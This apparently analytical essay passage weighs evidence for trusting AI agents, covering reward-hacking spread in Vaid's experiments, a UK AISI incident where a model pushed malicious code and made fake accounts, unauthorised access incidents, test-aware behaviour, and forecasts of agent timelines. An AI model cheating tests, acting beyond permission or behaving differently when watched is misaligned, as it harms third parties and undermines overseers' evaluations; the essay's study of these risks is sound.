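Tesla, by contrast, lets owners use its driving software on almost any road, but they must supervise it constantly and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla has collected billions of miles this way, many of them on roads where Waymo has never driven. Those miles show how well the software and a driver perform together, so a low crash rate may owe much to the driver. When Tesla began its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it kept to a small area and put an employee in the passenger seat. Owners had already used the software extensively under supervision, but Tesla still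 had to build a separate record for driving with no one at the wheel.

A retailer whose employees approve every refund is in Tesla's position. The retailer can count how often employees correct the agent, and that count is much better evidence of how the agent would perform unsupervised than the share of customers who received the right refund.

Waymo's record carried over partly because driving in Los Angeles resembles driving in Phoenix, everyone can recognise a crash, and Waymo decides when its software changes. AI agents often lack these advantages.

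### When the next task is different in kind

An agent that issues capped refunds has to match each payment to a written policy. An agent that manages whole accounts must also notice when individually correct actions together harm the customer. Issuing refunds never tests that skill, so even ten thousand correct refunds can't be used to estimate how often the agent will fail at it.

In the shadow evaluations of AI research, the agent could run experiments but drew conclusions that didn't follow from them. Its engineering skill would have been a poor guide to whether it was ready to choose experiments.

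The earlier record still has some value. Training experiments suggest that working habits, such as keeping track of requirements, can carry over between bounded tasks. An agent that often breaks a simple refund policy is unlikely to handle a vague one well, so a bad record is a strong reason not to widen an agent's work. A good record is only a reason to begin testing the agent on the next task.

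### When an update replaces the system that earned the record

Waymo also updates its software, but an agent's developer may replace the entire model, sometimes with little input from the retailer. A retailer testing for rare failures at 100 cases a day would need ten months, and the model would probably be several versions out of date before the trial ended.

A new model can be better on average and still fail in new ways. Its mistakes may also be harder for the existing checks to catch.

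Greater ability can even remove what caused an agent's good record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It based this partly on the claim that experience with earlier Anthropic models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. A retailer makes the same inference when it trusts an updated agent because the old version behaved well.

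METR's reviewers accepted the report's conclusion but not much of its argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

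If the reviewers are right, a year without catastrophe is weak evidence that a much more capable model would be safe. A refund agent that has never exceeded its $200 cap may be complying with the limit, or it may have failed to find a way around it. The retailer has reason to trust a more capable version only if the agent was complying.

The review was relatively lightweight and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do such work.

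Limited capability is a legitimate reason to expect little harm, and researchers can measure it more easily than a model's aims. But they have to measure it again for each model. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

### When many copies fail together

Copies of one agent all share the same weaknesses, unlike human clerks, whose habits differ. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same improperly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software wrongly predicted how the truck would move.

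Agents that share a fault can also build up a long record without revealing it. Suppose a retailer's agents settle 1,000 claims a day and get 1% wrong on average. If the failures are independent, about ten will occur every day and the retailer will soon notice. If they all come from a fault triggered by an unusual event that happens on one day in a hundred, the agents will get every claim wrong on that day and none on the others. The chance that 90 days will pass without the event is 40% (0.99^90). The retailer would then have 90,000 correct claims, and if it treated them as independent, it would conclude that the failure rate was below one in 30,000.

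Copies can also influence one another. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code that cheated the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

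Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Those two groups may have differed in other ways, because a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat too. In a more controlled comparison, Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record and varied only their number.

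| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna seems to come mostly from one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone with that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 in teams without it. An agent with an excellent record could therefore start cheating after a company makes a small change to its instructions.

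Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so anyone who tested the network on only that problem would have thought it safe.

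The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were also programming problems with a planted fault, so they can't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

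Cheating has spread without a planted example, though. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the grading program. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

It is less clear how much agents cause one another to misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents shared improper methods on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behaviour more than caused it.

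A retailer's shared record might be a file of settled claims that its agents consult as examples. One improper refund marked "approved" in that file could then affect how the agents handle many other customers' claims.

### When a model takes the situation for a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. It had run one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

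Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do such a thing, because the conditions were unusual. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that they had not told the models to stay off the internet. Mythos 5 was also available only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work.

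At first, the institute couldn't tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which reports the results of replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. It may not have believed the testers, but they could not prevent the attacks simply by correcting a misunderstanding.

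Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training should also improve the models' behavior in real use, but if they attacked less because they recognized the test, the replays provide little evidence of how they behave when they think nobody is testing them.

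Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of cases it believes are real but only 0.1% of cases it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will break the rule in about 0.3% of all tests, and the testers will underestimate the real rate about sevenfold. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

An agent can also make the opposite error and mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test developers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to a critic's list relayed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told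 Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of that mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from the statement. Whichever explanation is right, a model that does harm whenever it believes a situation is fictional needs very reliable information about what is real.

Developers who use the same tests to improve a model and to judge it may make the model more likely to recognize when it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

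### How far the usual replies go

Supporters of staged deployment can reply that nobody needs to trust an old record completely. A company can retest an agent after each update, give it a wider range of tasks gradually, limit the damage it can do and monitor it in use. The table rates how well each precaution deals with the four problems.

| Precaution | New kind of task | Updated model | Copies failing together | Recognised test |
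|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Only for tasks in the tests | Well, for common failures | Only if copies are tested together | Poorly |
| Slow widening | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on damage | Only for harm that people foresee | Well, if the limits hold | Well, if one limit covers all copies | Well, if the limits hold |
| Monitoring | Only if people can recognise failure | Partly | Partly | Partly |

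Retesting after an update gives the new model its own record. A retailer can run thousands of old claims through the model in an afternoon, which makes common failures easy to find, but this could still miss rare failures and any that the old claims don't trigger. Vaid recommends that tests let agents see one another's graded work, because a model that behaves well alone can behave badly in a team. Neither kind of test helps much if the model can detect that it is being tested.

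Slow widening exposes an agent to real cases, which it has less reason to think are tests. If the retailer first gives an updated agent 1% of its claims, a fault that ruins a whole day's work will affect ten customers instead of 1,000. But the retailer will wait just as long for the day that triggers the fault. A small pilot may also miss problems that arise only when many agents share their work. Slow widening is least useful when the next task can't be tried on a small scale, such as negotiating a supply contract.

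Limits on damage can work even if nobody can predict why an agent will fail. The limit has to cover all the copies together, because a cap of $5,000 a day on each of 100 agents still permits losses of $500,000 a day. The agent must also be unable to change or bypass it. The UK institute is adding finer controls on network access to its tests, which would have blocked much of what Mythos 5 did without any change to the model. But someone has to foresee a harm before setting a limit on it. A cap on refunds won't stop an agent from making a promise in an email that the company must honour.

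Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, but often only after they begin. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and is now building monitoring that works during a test. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents, which had happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

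Catching one bad result may not stop the next. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of those cheats in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted. Two warnings worked better than one, and reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 agents to 2 when the cheat had no label.

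A programmer can show within minutes that a test is faulty, which makes early warnings possible. But if an agent gives generous discounts to keep customers happy, its monitors may need months to learn whether that was a mistake. By then, other agents may have copied the policy, and the developer may have replaced the agent's model.

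## How soon will agents be trusted with open-ended work?

Forecasts about agents often merge three questions: when agents will be able to do open-ended work, when they will do it reliably, and when organisations will let them. These can happen years apart. A retailer's agent might plan one excellent quarter of customer service long before it could plan ten good ones in a row, and even then the retailer might want a manager to approve the next plan. Permission can also come too early. PocketOS's agent had the power to delete a live database before anyone had shown that the agent was reliable.

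Most published dates are about ability. The best-known slow forecast is mainly about reliability.

### The decade of agents

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among those who called 2025 the "year of agents", according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy replied in October 2025 that it would be the decade of agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him what would take so long. Karpathy said he meant an agent "almost like an employee or an intern", and that the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough for that, used computers badly and didn't remember what people told them. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

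Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described progress there as a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine of reliability, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each further nine takes about the same amount of work, even though it removes far fewer failures than the one before. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines while he was there. He had a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, years before the public could hire one.

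At that pace, each additional nine takes 20 to 30 months. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need four more nines to reach 99.999%, which would take roughly seven to ten years. Karpathy didn't derive his ten years this way, so this is only an illustration of how a system can look nearly finished and still be most of a decade from unsupervised use.

Patel objected that carmakers had spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Copies of a model are also much cheaper than cars. Karpathy agreed that software would spread faster than anything physical, but he thought that models still had many gaps and that software engineering involved more kinds of situation than driving. He also thought a serious programming mistake could do almost unlimited harm. If agents gained several nines of reliability within a year or two on work where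 mistakes do serious harm, that would be strong evidence against Karpathy's forecast.

He had also seen people attempt agents too early. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that learned to use web pages by trial and error with a mouse and keyboard. It succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from, and he now thinks the project should have waited for language models.

### Which claim did Karpathy change?

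Karpathy had told Patel that agents "just don't work", but he changed his mind within about two months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left 20% to agents, and that by December the shares had reversed. By March 2026, he hadn't typed a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes an agent finishing a weekend project, a dashboard for analysing video, in 30 minutes.

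He withdrew a claim about current programming agents. In the posts that The Decoder quotes, he doesn't withdraw the ten-year estimate for an agent that works like an employee, or say that agents can now learn on the job. He still complained that they built on unchecked assumptions and didn't ask for clarification when confused. They also needed people for direction, judgement and taste. In a spring 2026 talk that Dubach summarises, he said he was becoming a bottleneck himself, because someone still had to know what to build and why.

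Part of the apparent reversal comes from definitions. Willison (2025) pointed out in October that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like a hired worker, whereas Willison means a model using tools in a loop. Useful agents of Willison's kind already existed in 2025. Karpathy's comment on the present went out of date quickly, which is a reason to be wary of his intuition, but nobody can check his ten-year forecast until about 2035.

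### Adoption as the slow step

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect delay. AI methods, the products built with them and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. Methods can improve in months, but companies must then find uses, make the products dependable, retrain staff and rearrange their work. Liability for mistakes also has to be settled in law and insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if methods keep improving quickly.

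Its main historical example is electricity. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around electric motors, rather than just replacing the steam engine with one. A retailer that puts an agent into a process built for clerks might likewise gain little until it redesigns the process.

Open-ended work adds a further delay because evidence of how well agents do it arrives slowly. Even if a retailer started using a perfect planning agent at the end of 2027, it wouldn't see twenty good quarterly plans until the end of 2032. The retailer could shorten the wait by relying on other companies' experience, to the extent that their customers resemble its own.

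The early evidence is mixed. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which broadly fits the normal-technology view. Adoption in programming, however, has been much faster than electrification was. Karpathy changed how he worked within weeks, and he suspected that more than a tenth of engineers were doing something similar. But programmers can check and undo much of an agent's work, so they have less reason to wait. It would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view if, within a few years, many companies gave agents consequential, hard-to-check work, stopped reviewing it, and had no reason to regret it.

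### Extrapolating from task length

The simplest forecast of rapid progress extends METR's trend in time horizons. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year and concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, was probably about three years away. The post attributed some of the speed to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning and expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending was a large part of the total and had less room to grow. METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

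Recent forecasters have more often been too cautious about this trend than too bold. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded in March that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

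The figure reported in November was about a working week, at the top of Cotra's January range but less than half her March guess. It is an imperfect test of either forecast because METR had added harder and more open-ended tasks by then, and her guess was about tasks like the old ones.

A horizon of 100 hours would still be far short of a year-long project, but Cotra suggests that this may matter less than it seems because longer work is easier to divide. Different people can build separate parts of a month-long project, whereas they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide a project of any size among the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole is the most open-ended part of the job, and might itself be a two-month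 task.

Agents are also some way from being consistent. Their 80% horizon is roughly seven to ten hours. Reaching 80 hours would take another three to three and a half doublings, or about a year at the current pace, and agents would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

On bounded tasks, extrapolation and the march of nines are more compatible than they sound. Once failures on a task of fixed length are rare, both imply that each further nine takes about as long as the last. With a constant hazard, each doubling of the agent's horizon roughly halves its failure rate on that task, so another nine takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Under the Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, a nine takes about 5.5 doublings, or 20 months, which matches the faster of Karpathy's two rates at Tesla. The two approaches' estimates of the time per nine differ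 by a factor of at most two and a half.

### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the scenario, AI would take over programming and then AI research. Each generation of systems would build a better one in less time, and by the end of 2027 AI would far surpass people.

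The group's latest forecast relies heavily on one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) takes this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

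All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They count this as reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The second forecast is about capability, so it could come true while most offices still require human approval.

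The group's dates have moved a great deal in both directions:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears; Kokotajlo's own median is already 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030 |
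| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Everyone in the group expects one in 2027 |

The December change comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the April medians come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an earlier Kokotajlo forecast, the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, as reading like a basically reasonable history of the next four years.

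The size of these changes is a reason not to plan around any one date, even though it is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives. The November evidence was also unlikely under the group's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up this much by November. The group then kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate and took the new dates from those, so this part of the forecast depends on cases the model had rated as unlikely. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid 2027 to mid 2028.

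Outsiders can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) stresses that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But part of the doubling is a faster rise in benchmark scores, as combined in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the doubling is better evidence of faster progress on work that a program can score than of better judgement.

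For a related reason, the group stopped relying heavily on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, although programmers may overestimate the speedup.

### The companies' own dates

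OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its earlier target of a "research intern" on time. The intern can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue, so the intern was a milestone in bounded work. The automated researcher would need to make more of those decisions itself.

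Two months later, OpenAI published success rates. Without help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. These November figures are closer to a measure of reliability than the September announcement, which was about capability. An agent can sometimes finish work that takes days and still fail more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon.

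OpenAI might also choose not to keep to its date. It reported that agents were doing three days' work for each day of work its researchers did, but its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

Earlier predictions by company heads tended to be right about the direction but too early. In the essay *Reflections* (January 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. By Karpathy's account, programming agents barely worked until December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Two months after that deadline, Karpathy was still writing most of his code by hand, but a few months later he was writing none of it by hand.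 One programmer's habits can't show whether the forecast was right for the whole industry, but they suggest it was off by months for early adopters, a small error compared with the decade that Karpathy had in mind.

Company heads also have an incentive to predict early dates. Karpathy attributed much of the excessive optimism about AI to fundraising and attention-seeking.

### Doubts about language models themselves

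Some researchers think that improving current methods will never be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed instead in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) a system that would learn how the world works largely by observing it and would plan by predicting the results of possible actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that neural networks are unreliable outside their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and reasoning.

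If LeCun is right, an agent planning discounts would need to predict how customers will react to an offer they have never seen, and training on text alone would prepare it poorly for that. Neither argument includes a date by which agents could do such work.

Both men have underestimated language models. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, shortly before years of rapid progress in programming and mathematics. His complaint that the models are unreliable has held up better than the claim in his title, judging by OpenAI's own figures for November 2026.

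If agents built on ordinary language models showed dependable judgement in unfamiliar situations, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. It would be weaker evidence against Marcus's, because agents already run conventional programs and proof checkers, which he could count as the symbolic part.

| Forecast | Event | Expected | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents work like employees | About 2035 | Several nines gained within a year or two on costly work |
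| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Companies soon stop reviewing hard-to-check work, without regret |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% horizon above 100 hours on software tasks | End of 2026 | A shorter horizon on comparable tasks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 | Agents still need people to choose and judge most experiments |
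| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI preferable to all human researchers | 2027 | Progress stops accelerating, or judgement stays flat through 2027 |

### Does judgement improve along with checkable skill?

These forecasts differ mostly over whether agents' judgement also improves when they practise on work that can be checked, such as programming. If it does, faster progress in programming will soon produce agents that can choose goals and recognise good results. Otherwise, agents could still need people to write their instructions, even if they become very good at carrying them out.

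The AI Futures Project's calculations depend on the first answer. One of its extrapolations tracks "research taste", a researcher's ability to pick worthwhile experiments. In the median simulated history that fits METR's estimate, Anthropic's AI had matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. The group inferred this from the overall speed of progress and didn't test it directly.

Direct tests of public models are evidence against the claim that AI research taste has reached the level of a typical researcher. In the November rerun of *TASTE*, the newest models were near or below chance at choosing between research proposals, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both tests were narrow, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. But if research taste had reached that level, we would expect at least a clear rise in such scores.

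Scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects have risen rapidly. This is stronger evidence for the view that agents will soon be trusted with open-ended work, but it shows improvement in deciding how to do a job more than in deciding which job to do.

Each side found support in the reports of November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues at METR emphasised rapid improvement in the capabilities that matter for AI research. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Naam drew a stronger conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's data about their own staff. The *AI 2027* scenario's task lengths at 80% success were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

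The scenario is still possible despite the hundredfold gap, because closing it would take a little under seven doublings, or about two years at METR's current pace. The gap will widen instead if OpenAI's in-house horizon keeps growing as slowly as Naam found, but his data cover only June to October, too short a period to establish a trend. One objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but Naam can't test this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

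### Learning on the job

Some researchers think that judgement depends on learning on the job, an ability that present models lack. A new employee who handles complaints for a year learns which customers exaggerate, which managers say yes and which promises the warehouse can't keep. Most of this never appears in a manual. A deployed agent starts each case with the same model, plus whatever notes someone has saved for it.

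Karpathy told Patel that training leaves a model with only a "hazy recollection" of what it read, while the text it is currently reading acts as working memory. Patel said that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its permanent weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes in temporary memory for each token it is currently reading, some 35 million times as much. An agent can therefore use the details of its current case very well. When the session ends, the temporary memory is erased, and none of it is added to the weights unless the developer trains the model again.

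Better notes might be enough. In 2025, Karpathy imagined a giant scratchpad that models edit as they work and that other models can read, and he said nothing like it existed. Simple versions now exist, such as the memory files that the agent in the iPhone app experiment kept for itself. But notes don't carry everything over. In Vaid's experiments, the influence of an accepted cheat mostly faded when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. That loss was welcome, but a similar loss would hurt a retailer if it erased most of what an agent had learned about its customers over a year.

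Developers could also retrain the model on what its copies have learned. All of them could then gain one agent's lesson at once, which isn't possible in a human workforce. But live work is hard to use as training data, and retraining could spread bad habits as widely as good ones.

Patel said he couldn't tell whether continual learning was a 5-year, 10-year or 50-year problem, and Karpathy replied with only his intuition. A more direct test would be to have two identical agents plan a company's next quarter, one with a year's notes on the company and one with none. If the agent with notes made clearly better plans, and its advantage kept growing as the notes accumulated, agents might not need a new way of learning. If the advantage levelled off after a few weeks, a longer time horizon would do little to make agents as useful as an experienced employee.
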